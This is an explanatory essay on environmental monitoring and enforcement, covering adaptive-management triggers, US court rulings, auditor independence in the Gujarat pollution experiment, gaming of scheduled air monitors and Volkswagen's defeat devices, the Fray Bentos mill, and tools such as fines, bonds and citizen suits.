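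Even NEPA has required some detail. When the US Forest Service proposed to allow sheep grazing in a national forest and recreation area in Idaho, it at first committed only to monitoring the effects. A judge found this deficient because the Service had not explained its monitoring strategy or methods. The Service then wrote a supplement with annual indicators of the condition of the land, goals for each indicator at named sites, and a list of responses if a site fell short: changing the grazing season, reducing the number of animals or closing an area. In 2011 the court upheld the revised plan.

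That was a better result than most challengers get. Page reports in *Irreconcilable Differences or Comfortably Compatible* (Environmental Law Institute, 2022) that vagueness claims against these plans under NEPA fail more often than they succeed. A plan that has survived a NEPA challenge may therefore still have any of the three defects.

### Red, yellow and green

A trigger is an advance commitment to take a stated action when a threshold is reached. Schultz and Nie sort triggers into red, yellow and green. A red trigger marks a legal limit that nobody may cross. A yellow trigger means that a protected resource is being harmed, so managers must add mitigation, change their approach or slow down. A green trigger means that conditions are good enough for more development.

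An agency can lose in court if it doesn't distinguish warning thresholds from limits. Under a temporary plan for snowmobiles in Yellowstone, the National Park Service set thresholds for noise and air quality, and monitoring showed that the snowmobiles had exceeded them several times. When conservation groups sued over the next plan, the Service said that the thresholds had only been warnings. This was a fair point about warning thresholds, but the Service could not say what the limits were, and it lost the case in 2008.

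Green triggers get less attention, though staged approval depends on them. In the Pinedale Anticline gas field in Wyoming, the Bureau of Land Management closed some leases to drilling at the start. It would consider opening them after five years, once the companies had restored a comparable area elsewhere to working habitat. Green triggers also need evidence. In 2000, the Bureau concluded in its own study that about five years of data were needed before considering a change to the protection of the red tree vole, a small rodent of the north-western forests. It downgraded the vole in 2002 and removed the protection in 2003, arguing that adaptive management allowed this. An appeal court ruled in 2006 that such a large change needed a new environmental study.

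### Where to set the trigger

Schultz and Nie regard this as the hardest question about triggers, and Pinedale shows how many ways there are to argue about a single number. The Bureau had to choose a response from a list if the mule deer declined by 15 percent, in one year or cumulatively, compared with a reference area. The three largest operators put up $36 million to pay for monitoring and mitigation. A 15 percent decline sounds strict, but the Bureau measured it from 2006, six years after drilling had intensified. If a herd had already fallen from 5,000 to 4,000 by then, the trigger would trip at 3,400, which is 32 percent below where the herd began. (These herd sizes are invented, but conservationists did accuse the Bureau of resetting the baseline to absorb earlier losses.)

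They also complained that the Bureau had counted the Pinedale deer as part of a larger herd. If 2,000 of the herd's 20,000 deer lived near the wells, all 2,000 could disappear and the count would fall by only 10 percent.

Monitoring can't settle some disagreements, because they are about values more than counting. When the federal government handed the management of wolves in the northern Rockies to the states, the states based their triggers on a recovery target of 30 breeding pairs and 300 wolves. The groups that challenged them wanted 2,000 to 5,000 wolves.

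Once people agree on what to protect, the choice between an early and a late trigger is partly arithmetic. In the river index example, monthly differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a fall of 5 points is the harm that matters. Suppose the baseline is long enough to treat as exact, the months are independent, and the authority checks the average of 12 samples each year.

| Fall in the yearly average that trips the trigger | Chance of at least one false alarm in ten years | Average wait before a real fall of 5 trips it |
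|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 80% | 1.3 years |
| 5 points | 35% | 2 years |
| 8 points | 3% | 6.7 years |

If reaching the trigger closes the factory, 3 points is much too low, because a harmless factory would probably close within the decade. But at 8 points, a harmful factory would typically damage the river for more than six years before anyone had to act.

The evidence needed to trigger a response should depend on what the response costs. A response is worth making when the probability of real harm is greater than the cost of the response divided by the damage it would prevent. If a response costs 1 and would prevent damage of 20, it is worth making at a probability above 5 percent. If it costs 10, the probability has to be above 50 percent. An early yellow trigger should therefore lead to a cheap response, such as extra sampling, while expensive responses should wait for stronger evidence.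 For example, requiring two bad years in a row at the 3-point level cuts the chance of a false alarm in any given pair of years to 2 percent, and still catches a real fall of 5 points in 57 percent of pairs.

A plan with several triggers produces more false alarms than a plan with one. Suppose 13 salmon runs varied independently, and each kept falling below its warning level 20 percent of the time, as it had in the past. At least one run would then be below its level about 95 percent of the time. The real figure for the Columbia would be lower, because its runs share an ocean and tend to rise and fall together. Oregon could still be right that the levels were too low, because they were based on years when the runs were already depleted.

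Early triggers can be expensive even when they work. The Northwest Forest Plan of 1994 covered federal forests in the Pacific Northwest and required special treatment for about 400 little-known species. For some of them, agencies had to survey before logging and protect any site where they found the species. According to Jack Ward Thomas, who had chaired the team behind the original design, officials usually just cancelled the timber sale. He gives this as one reason why the plan produced much less timber than forecast. The agencies had also predicted a loss of up to 5 percent of the northern spotted owl's habitat, but monitoring found a loss of less than 1 percent after 15 years. The cancelled sales probably helped, though other parts of the plan also restricted logging.

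Setting a trigger too late is often worse than setting it too early, because habitat damage can take years to show up in animal numbers. Schultz and Nie point out that American agencies often list a species as endangered well after its population has fallen below a viable level. They recommend a series of triggers ending with the legal limit, and want managers to change course before an ecosystem reaches a point from which it may not recover.

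A trigger can even prevent the regulator from acting. Under grazing rules it issued in 2006, the Bureau of Land Management could not correct a rancher's practices for breaching its standards unless monitoring data showed that a change was necessary. But the Bureau did not have the money or staff for even minimal monitoring. Under rules like these, practices can continue unchanged because nobody has measured their effects. A plan should therefore require some action when data are missing.

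### Fixed responses or discretion?

A decent argument against fixing responses in advance is that people use adaptive management because they do not understand the system well, so they may not be able to choose the right remedy years before a problem appears. If salmon numbers fall, the cause might be the dams, the fishing fleet, predators or ocean conditions, so a rule that always cuts fishing will sometimes be wrong. The court in the Wyoming gas case had this in mind when it refused to require fixed plans for projects that last half a century.

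The case for fixing responses in advance rests mostly on how people and agencies behave. It is much harder to decide to cut water deliveries in a dry year, when farmers are pressing for water, than beforehand. Doremus favours commitments negotiated in advance because the decision can then be made before the controversy starts. Schultz and Nie add that agencies habitually seek discretion, and that "flexibility" in a plan may satisfy this habit more than it helps them learn.

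The salmon plan suggests a compromise. It fixed the limit, the operators' duty to find another way to comply, and the point in the year by which the government had to reopen its opinion. It left the operators to work out how to cool the river, which nobody could have known in advance.

A menu of responses is a weaker compromise, because an agency can choose the mildest item. At Pinedale the list ran from buying out leases to improving habitat, and also included suspending leases if the companies volunteered. A better plan would specify what the response has to achieve and add a default that takes effect if nobody decides in time. If the smelt plan had required pumping to drop by a stated amount unless the team chose something better within 30 days, the fish would have been protected even if the team never met. Some alarms will be false, so the default should be easy to reverse, like cutting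 back the pumps for a month rather than demolishing a dam.

A list of triggers cannot cover a harm that its authors did not foresee. Nobody writing triggers in 1990 would have included vultures dying from a painkiller for cattle. Under American habitat conservation plans, which are agreements between the government and landowners about protected species, the landowner must carry out the agreed responses to changes that the plan anticipated. If something unforeseen happens, the landowner can generally carry on as before, under a policy called "no surprises". This gives landowners a reason to sign, but it leaves the species exposed to unforeseen harm. A monitoring plan therefore needs a general power to reopen the approval when monitoring finds serious harm of any kind. It also needs some penalty for an operator who ignores a trigger.

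### Has the Supreme Court changed the test?

The Supreme Court's May 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* has made vague plans easier to defend under NEPA, but has not removed the need for detail. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the justices held by eight votes to none that the lower court should have given the agency "substantial deference". They also held that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate oil wells and refineries at either end of the line. Courts must now largely leave such judgements to the agency, including how much detail a study needs, although the case itself was not about adaptive management.

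Lower courts have followed the ruling. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reviews 44 decisions that applied it and finds that agencies won over 80 percent. O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues' *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026) reports that judges have extended the same deference to environmental assessments, the shorter studies that agencies write for smaller projects. Law firms wrote both reviews for clients who mostly want projects approved, though nothing suggests that the firms miscounted. The win rate is weak evidence of a change in how judges treat monitoring plans, because challenges for vagueness usually failed before 2025 as well. Neither review describes a ruling that depended on a plan's triggers.

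The closest cases concern "condition-based" forestry, in which the Forest Service approves logging or thinning across a wide area and decides later exactly where to do it. In December 2025 a federal judge in Montana cancelled the approval of one such project near Yellowstone. According to the National Law Review, the judge accepted that condition-based management can be lawful, but not when the agency puts off deciding the details of location that determine the environmental effects. ArentFox Schiff's *Montana Decision Reaffirms That Federal Environmental Laws Require Specific, Record Based Analyses* says the decision appears to be one of the first defeats for an agency under NEPA since Seven County. WilmerHale describes a similar defeat in Washington State, where the maps and the plan were too vague for the public to comment on.

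Bloomberg Law's *Wyoming Oil Drilling Project Approvals Rejected by Federal Judge* (2026) reports that a judge threw out the environmental study behind thousands of oil wells because the agency had not properly considered drilling them in phases, even though it recognised that phasing would reduce emissions.

The stricter rulings on smelt, bears and salmon rest on the Endangered Species Act, which Seven County did not interpret. WilmerHale notes that a few judges have begun to use Seven County's language of deference in cases under that Act, and expects opponents of projects to rely more on statutes other than NEPA. That will help opponents where a project threatens a protected species. The mule deer at Pinedale are not a protected species, so a court is now less likely to object to a weak trigger for a herd like theirs than it was in 2024.

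## Who should do the measuring, and who should see the results?

The operator should usually do the routine measuring, because its staff are on site every day. But someone the operator neither chooses nor pays should check a random sample of the results, and the public should be able to see both the operator's results and the checks. Otherwise, a trigger gives little protection if the operator loses money when it reports a high number.

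Whoever does the measuring needs access to the activity, the skill to measure it and a reason to find harm. None of the usual candidates has all three:

| Who measures | Access | Skill | Reason to find harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Constant, inside the plant | Good on its own process, often poor on wildlife | Weak, since bad results cost it money |
| A consultant the operator pays | Whatever the operator allows | High | Weak, since the operator decides who gets the next contract |
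| A consultant paid from a common fund | Depends on a legal right of entry | High | Moderate, and stronger if someone checks the consultant's accuracy |
| The regulator | A legal right of entry, but few visits | Varies, and staff are often short | Mixed, since finding harm is its job but it approved the project |
| Affected people | Constant outside the fence, none inside | Local knowledge, few instruments | Strong |

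The last column is a little too simple. An operator may want to find a leak while it is cheap to fix, and neighbours who hate a factory may blame it for harm it did not cause. Still, the best experiment on this question suggests payment arrangements matter a great deal.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, required highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Among other safeguards, an audit firm could serve the same factory for only three years in a row and could lose its certificate for false reports. But by 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all thought the results were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors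 were probably not taking all the required samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
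- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

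Checking one reading in five is a stronger deterrent than it may appear. If an auditor invents the results at ten plants, there is an 89 percent chance that a college will revisit at least one.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, where the auditors did not know that anyone might check. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings.

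Across all the pollutants, about 44 percent of readings at these plants were actually over the limit, but the auditors reported only about 16 percent as over, so they reported roughly 35 percent as many breaches as there were. At that rate, the chance of catching harm would be below the 0.375 that the worked decision required, even if the instruments were perfect and the regulator always acted.

Under the new rules, about 39 percent of readings were over the limit, and the auditors reported that 33 percent were. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement cannot be due simply to better auditors joining the scheme.

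The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28 percent cut. This estimate is less certain than the one for honesty, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

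Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's behavior, which gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to fear an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where it was up to one and a half times the limit.

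The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although this was not a randomised comparison. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, because an auditor nobody checks can keep the extra money or share it with the factory. The trial also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300.

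The regulator could instead do all the measuring itself, but Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants. In a companion experiment, according to the research team's grant summary on Grantome, more frequent official inspections improved compliance only modestly and were expensive, because officials had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

### Keeping auditors independent

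Gujarat began assigning auditors to factories at random across the state in 2015. Software now makes the matches, and the factories pay a fixed price. Rules issued by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) introduced random assignment for environmental audits nationally. But they also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, without explaining how this fits with random assignment. If companies can choose their auditors for some of the work, auditors will have a reason to build a reputation for leniency, which the Gujarat reform was meant to prevent.

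Even if a polluter cannot choose who measures its pollution, it may still find a way to pay them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines Chinese cities whose air monitors are run by outside firms. Which firm a city was assigned was unrelated to its economy or environment. But some cities then gave other contracts to the firm that ran their monitors, and air pollution dropped around the time they signed. Banning such contracts would be a sensible addition to random assignment.

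### Days and tests that people can predict

The auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, under both the old rules and the new ones. A factory could therefore switch on its filters for the day, and an honest auditor would record a clean result.

American air monitoring has the same weakness on a much larger scale. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors to decide whether each county meets national limits on fine particles. Many monitors run only one day in six, because someone has to collect and analyse the filters by hand. The EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and may lose federal money for roads, so local governments and businesses have a reason to keep the air clean on those dates.

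Ground monitors cannot measure pollution on days when they are off, so Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used data from a NASA satellite. It passes over at about 10:30 every morning and estimates the particles in the air from how they scatter and absorb sunlight. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Nothing else that affects air quality is likely to follow the monitors' six-day cycle, since weekends come every seven days and weather has no fixed schedule.

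Around monitors that ran only on some days, pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days. There was no such gap around monitors that ran daily. When a monitor closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the dates that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to the next day.

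A gap of 1.6 percent is small, but it was concentrated where it could change whether a county met the limit. The gap was more than 7 percent when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and almost zero when the air had recently been clean. Suppose that a county's true average is 15.5 micrograms per cubic metre, against the limit of 15 that applied at the time. If the air at ground level were 7 percent dirtier on unmonitored days all year, the monitor would record about 14.6, and the county would pass.

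Zou could not identify everyone responsible, but he found that local governments were 10 percent more likely to issue a public warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. This increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, so factories or others were probably responsible for much of the remaining gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. Counties where many factories made wood products, an industry that pollutes heavily and often has spare capacity, were especially likely to have large gaps.

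More frequent sampling appears to solve most of the problem. At monitors that ran one day in three, the gap was below 0.3 percent and not statistically significant, although Zou saw some signs that people could still game that schedule. In 1993, the EPA estimated that a site cost $41,000 a year to run daily and $21,000 to run every sixth day. Sampling less often saved about $12 million a year across the country, which is little compared with what the limits cost industry. Sampling on secret random dates would be another solution, but the EPA wanted to avoid the administrative cost. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), some sites still run only once every three, six or 12 days.

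Volkswagen automated this kind of evasion. Regulators measured the exhaust of new diesel cars in a laboratory, on rollers, with a standard sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

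The laboratory staff were skilled and independent of Volkswagen, but they missed the excess emissions because the cars behaved differently in the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the emissions limit and another 5 to 20 times. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted the truth in September 2015.

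For factories, the nearest equivalent of a road test is continuous monitoring. Many plants in Surat, Gujarat, now have devices that send live readings of their particle emissions. J-PAL reports that when a random half of 344 such plants also had to trade permits to pollute, they cut emissions by 20 to 30 percent compared with the rest. Both halves had the devices, so plants with live readings alone were still emitting a lot of pollution they could have avoided.

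### Monitoring for a lender

A bank that finances a project can make monitoring a term of the loan. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, lent to the Fray Bentos pulp mill and required four performance reports by independent consultants. The first report came before the mill opened, the second after six months of operation, and the others after the 2008 and 2009 monitoring years, according to GlobeNewswire's *IFC published the monitoring results of Fray Bentos first year of operation* (2009).

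A lender can withhold money, so it has more influence over a company than most neighbours do. But it also wants the project to earn enough to repay the loan, and a finding of serious harm would embarrass the lender as well as the company. The monitoring series at Fray Bentos covered little more than the first two years of a mill built to run for decades.

The consultants were EcoMetrix, a Canadian firm. According to the title page of their first report, *Planta de celulosa Orion, Uruguay* (2007), they prepared it for Botnia, the mill's operator. The report was independent in that outside specialists wrote it to meet a lender's requirements, but their client was the company they were examining. After the mill had operated for six months, EcoMetrix compared data from before and after the opening and concluded that the mill had not changed the river's water quality, according to MercoPress'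 *Uruguay Botnia pulp mill has not affected air and water quality* (2008).

That conclusion may well have been right, and the International Court of Justice later found no conclusive evidence of harm either. But six months is a very short time to detect a change in a river, and critics had an obvious reason to distrust the source. Matta (2009), an Argentine chemical engineer, argued in *Botnia Fray Bentos and the environment of Uruguay River basin* that EcoMetrix's findings contradicted the figures in its own reports. Matta could make this argument because the figures were public.

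In August 2009 a residents' group from Gualeguaychú, on the Argentine side, complained to the IFC's own watchdog, the CAO, that the reports were biased. The CAO (2010) found that the monitoring of air emissions went beyond what the IFC's guidelines required, and it closed the case. Its task was to check whether the IFC had followed its policies, so it did not test the river again.

CAO did find a problem with the IFC's statement to its board that nobody in Fray Bentos or Gualeguaychú would smell the mill. The impact study had said that people in Fray Bentos might smell it when the plant malfunctioned, and CAO saw no technical basis for the IFC's stronger claim. The study had predicted no detectable smell in Gualeguaychú, but residents there later reported one, and CAO thought the prediction had understated the problem. Residents are well placed to detect smells, since they live there all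 day and the nuisance depends partly on what they perceive, but they are less able to judge dioxins in river mud, which was another of their complaints.

### Joint monitoring by two governments

After the 2010 judgment, Argentina and Uruguay agreed on more ambitious monitoring. Their *Agreement by exchange of notes* (2010) set up a committee of four scientists, two from each country, within the joint river commission. The committee could enter the mill with Uruguay's regulator up to 12 times a year. The regulator took every sample in duplicate and gave one to the committee. In return, the committee sampled the mouth of the Gualeguaychú River in Argentina on the same terms.

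This design suits two parties that distrust each other, because each side has scientists who would like to find the other's pollution, and both examine the same water. The committee sent most of its samples to accredited laboratories in Canada. It also made full use of its right of entry. Its report for November 2019, CARU's *Monitoreo conjunto en la Planta Orión (UPM-ex Botnia)* (2021), covers entry number 102, an average of one visit a month since June 2011.

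Publication was much slower. The agreement required the results to be public, but the first joint publication came in late 2016. The Argentine Foreign Ministry's *CARU delegation submits reports on monitoring activities conducted by Scientific Committee* (2016) summarises 50 visits made between 2011 and 2015. About 40 measured properties of the mill's process effluent, including phenols and heavy metals, never broke the rules. The exceptions were fairly minor:

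- The daily load of phosphorus was above the maximum set for the monthly average on three visits.
- The effluent was too warm on two visits.
- There was too much oil and grease on one visit.
- Solid debris turned up several times until the mill fitted sieves in 2014, and not afterwards.

The river on the Argentine side did worse in some respects. Ammonium at the mouth of the Gualeguaychú was over the limit in 35 of 50 samples.

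While the joint results remained unpublished, each government could publish its own version. In 2013, when the mill had been running for about six years, Argentina's foreign minister released the findings of the two Argentine scientists. They concluded that the mill was polluting the river with phosphorus and phenols, according to Notife's *La confirmación sobre Botnia*. The joint report later recorded no breach of the phenol limit in the effluent on any visit. Both statements could be true, because a mill can add phenols to a river without breaching a limit, but readers at the time had no joint data to judge by.

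Delays continued after 2016. CARU's *Monitoreo en el río Uruguay en la zona de influencia* (2023), the joint report on the 2019 samples, is dated four years after they were taken. Under the agreement, the purpose of the monitoring was "early warning". The committee reported to the commission every month, so officials could still get early warning, but anglers and swimmers could not.

### What public access adds

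Under the professional principles for follow-up, operators should publish their results and involve the people affected. Publishing lets outsiders check whether the conclusions follow from the data, as Matta did. Involving local people helps because they know things the monitors miss, such as when a smell arrives or where fish used to spawn.

Publishing a 400-page monitoring report is not enough if nobody has time to read it. At the Ekati diamond mine in northern Canada, a 1997 agreement created a small independent agency that reviews the company's monitoring and publishes its opinion. Indigenous organisations appoint some of the agency's directors, and the company must pay most of its costs. The agency does little measuring itself, so it is much cheaper than a second monitoring programme. Uruguay has a simpler arrangement, a follow-up commission for the mill. In minutes published by the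 Government of Uruguay (2021), the regulator presents the monitoring results and the dates and causes of bad smells, and the company answers questions.

There is less evidence that publication reduces pollution. In 2017, officials in the Indian state of Maharashtra began rating large factories from one to five stars and putting the ratings online. J-PAL reports that, in the pilot, publicly rating a factory made the regulator more likely to send it a legally actionable notice. If this finding holds up, publicity may work partly by making it harder for officials to ignore what they already know.

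Companies object that monitoring data can reveal trade secrets, and sometimes it does. To check Uruguay's limits on pollution per tonne of pulp, the joint committee needed the mill's production figures, which a competitor could use to estimate its costs. The committee asked the commission for the figures but still did not have them when it wrote the 2016 report, so it could not check those limits. A better solution is to give the figures to the inspectors in confidence and publish the calculated result. Secrecy about the pollution itself is much harder to defend, because other people have to breathe or drink it. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty with mostly European members, lets authorities protect commercial information but not information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment.

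India's 2025 rules protect companies much more. Auditors must keep everything about a project confidential unless someone authorises disclosure. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out that the rules require a public register of auditors but do not require anyone to publish the audits. People living near a factory therefore have no right under these rules to see what its auditor found.

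Privacy is a stronger objection when the monitoring covers people's health. In a village of 200, a table showing one case of a rare disease may identify the patient even without a name. Publishing totals for a larger area protects the patient but can hide a cluster of cases near the factory, so researchers bound by confidentiality may need access to the full records. The exact nesting sites of rare birds need similar care, because egg collectors could use published locations to find the nests.

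The public can also misread the data. Forty properties measured on 50 visits give about 2,000 results. If one result in 1,000 were wrongly high, a clean mill would appear to break a limit twice. After the 2016 release, the newspaper El Cronista reported that the study confirmed contamination in both rivers, and complained that the two foreign ministries' summary did not say how severe it was. The complaint was fair, because the summary mostly counted breaches without giving their size. Readers can tell a trivial breach from a serious one only if they have the measured value, the limit and the river's normal range.

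An operator might also look less carefully if it has to publish whatever it finds. That is a good reason to fix the sampling plan in advance and to publish any gaps in the data. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, tests whether American air monitors tend to shut down on days when the local government has itself forecast bad air. Anyone can run this kind of test if the authorities publish both the forecasts and the dates of the missing readings.

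## How are monitoring duties enforced?

If an operator neglects its monitoring, a regulator can fine it, stop the work, change or end the approval, keep a deposit or refuse to approve the next phase. In some countries, citizens can also sue. The law often gives regulators strong powers, but government auditors in Australia and India found that officials often did not check whether operators were keeping to their conditions, and few penalties follow when nobody checks. The US Food and Drug Administration does track the studies it requires from companies, and about three in ten are not on schedule. Even with this tracking, it finds it very hard to withdraw a product that people already use.

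### From a promise to a condition

A company's promise to monitor, made in its environmental impact assessment, becomes enforceable when the authority makes it a condition of approval. Without such a condition, a company that promised to survey frogs every spring has usually broken no law if it skips a year. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India found in *Environmental Clearance and Post Clearance Monitoring* (2016) that nobody monitored the commitments developers had made in connection with public hearings.

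A condition can also be too badly written to enforce. Under Australia's main environmental law, the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999, any project likely to significantly harm, for example, a threatened species needs the environment minister's approval. By June 2019 ministers had approved 1,050 such projects and refused 11, so the protection of these species depends almost entirely on the conditions attached to approvals.

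In 2020 the Australian National Audit Office, which examines government departments for Parliament, described the conditions placed on a housing and tourism development in Cairns. Spectacled flying-foxes, which are large fruit bats, roosted in trees on the site. The conditions required monitoring and forbade a "significant increase" in abandoned young, but defined "significant" only as "important, notable, or of consequence". The condition on reporting bad events referred to another condition by the wrong number, and officials corrected it only after a member of the public pointed it out.

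Wildlife carers then reported 426 abandoned young and 334 dead flying-foxes. The national science agency advised that deaths were significantly higher than in earlier years and that it knew of nothing similar at other roosts. Officials struggled to decide whether this counted as a significant increase. After a site visit, they found no evidence directly linking the deaths to the development.

A numerical threshold would have settled the argument about the increase, but not the argument about its cause. A better condition would have required the builders to stop work if, say, 50 young were abandoned in a season, whatever the cause, and to resume only after somebody had investigated.

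### Fines and stop orders

A fine follows a breach that somebody can prove, so it works best against an operator that has failed to do something definite, such as file a report. Australia has just raised its fines steeply. Skilling, Glaves and Shiel-Butera (2025), in *EPBC Act reforms*, explain that a court can now fine a company that breaches its conditions up to the highest of three amounts:

- A$16.5 million, which was the old maximum
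- three times what the company gained or saved by the breach
- 10 percent of its annual turnover, capped at A$825 million

For example, a mining company that saves A$20 million by clearing habitat without approval could now face a fine of A$60 million.

How strongly this deters the company depends on the chance of being caught. If *p* is the probability that the company has to pay, its expected gain is 20 − 60*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below one in three. The turnover rule raises the maximum fine for very large companies, but courts often impose less than the maximum.

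A fine for missing data may also be too small to deter a company that suspects a bad result. Skipping a survey saves the cost of the survey and may hide a result that would have closed the plant. If closure would cost A$50 million, the company would rather pay a A$1 million fine. The penalty for failing to measure therefore has to be comparable to the penalty for a bad result.

In the American federal acid rain programme, when a power station's pollution monitor is out of action, the operator must estimate the missing emissions, and the estimates become more pessimistic as the gaps add up. If the monitor has worked less than 80 percent of the time, the operator must assume the highest emissions the unit could produce. The operator has to surrender pollution allowances to cover the estimated emissions, so it has good reason to repair the monitor.

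Stop orders are faster than fines and can prevent damage. Australia's regulator previously had to ask a court for an injunction, but it can now issue an order itself, orally if the matter is urgent, for 14 days with one extension of up to 14 more. It can do so only if someone has broken the law or a condition, or is likely to, and the breach creates an imminent risk of serious damage. A missing water report would seldom meet that test, and a mine found to be killing fish despite obeying all its conditions probably wouldn't meet it either.

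### Changing the approval or letting it expire

The regulator needs the power to reopen the approval to deal with harm of that kind. Many laws grant this power, but agencies are reluctant to use it. In *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, Craig and Ruhl (2014) write that American agencies put great effort into analysing a decision beforehand so that it will survive a lawsuit, and that reopening a decision a court has upheld is "anathema to any sane agency". Reopening it invites another round of public comment and another lawsuit. Craig and Ruhl drafted a model law with a separate procedure for decisions that agencies expect to revise, though they think most decisions should not go through it.

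When an approval expires, the operator must submit evidence to continue, so the regulator does not have to prove that the activity is harmful. An operator that has not monitored the activity will lack that evidence. The EU uses this approach for some medicines, whose conditional approvals last one year at a time.

This works only if approvals actually lapse. An American permit to discharge into a river runs for at most five years, but if the company applies for renewal on time and the regulator is slow, the old permit normally stays in force. Similarly, Monsanto applied in 2007 to renew the EU approval for growing MON 810, an insect-resistant maize, and farmers were still planting it under the old approval in 2024. If a regulator is short of staff, a ten-year licence can therefore continue indefinitely without a decision to renew it.

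Phased approval has the same advantage and is easier to enforce, because nobody has to shut anything down. If a salmon farmer can add cages only after two years of acceptable seabed data, the farmer will press the laboratory for results. But this incentive ends with the last phase, because a company that has all the cages it wants doesn't need further approval.

### Bonds and lawsuits by citizens

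A bond is money, or a guarantee from a bank or insurer, that the operator provides in advance and gets back when it has met its obligations. It is the only tool here that still works well when the operator is bankrupt. If the authority returns the bond only when monitoring shows that the site is clean, every year without monitoring data also costs the operator money.

The amount of a bond is hard to set because the authority has to rely on the same predictions that often prove too optimistic. Pegasus Gold, which ran the Zortman and Landusky mines in Montana, went bankrupt in 1998. Its bonds did not cover the long-term treatment of the contaminated water, and governments have since paid for much of it. A large enough bond would cover such costs, but it would tie up money that a small company may not have.

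Citizens can help enforce monitoring duties when the regulator does nothing. Under the American Clean Water Act, people affected by a polluter can sue after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case. The company's own monitoring reports are public and usually provide the proof, and failing to file them is also a violation. The people who sue benefit from cleaner water, but any fines go to the Treasury.

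These suits enforce the terms of the permit, so a company that complies with its permit is largely safe from them, even if the fish in the river are dying. The Supreme Court widened this gap between compliance and water quality in March 2025, when it ruled in *City and County of San Francisco v. EPA* that a discharge permit must specify what the operator has to do, and may not simply make the operator responsible for the quality of the water it discharges into.

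So most of the tools deal better with one kind of problem than the other:

| Tool | If the operator fails to monitor | If monitoring finds harm but the operator broke no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Works, if monitoring is a clear condition | Rarely applies |
| Stop order | Applies only if serious damage is likely | Depends on the law, and often requires a breach |
| Reopening the approval | Possible under some laws | Works, and this is its main purpose |
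| Approval that lapses | Works, because the operator cannot support its renewal | Works, but only at renewal |
| Bond | Works, if repayment depends on data | Pays for repairs, if the terms cover them |
| Phased approval | Works until the last phase | Works until the last phase |
| Lawsuit by citizens | Works, if the duty is in the permit | Rarely applies |

A legal system that relies on fines and lawsuits can therefore punish a missing report severely but have no way to respond to a complete report that shows bad results.

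### What the auditors found in Australia

Australia's auditors have examined these conditions repeatedly. The Australian National Audit Office's *Managing Compliance with Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 Conditions* (2014) reports that in September 2013 about 24 officials, working mostly from their desks, monitored compliance with about 8,000 conditions on 635 approved projects. Each official was responsible for more than 300 conditions on average.

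The auditors sampled 64 projects, a tenth of the total. For 44 of them, they found little evidence that the department had actively monitored compliance. Operators of ten projects owed 22 plans, many more than 18 months late, and the department did not know that eight were overdue. Staff missed many breaches, or noticed them but did not report them to anyone who could act. Most of these breaches were technical, such as a late plan. But the plans set out how a project will limit its harm, so a plan that arrives 18 months into construction may be too late to help.

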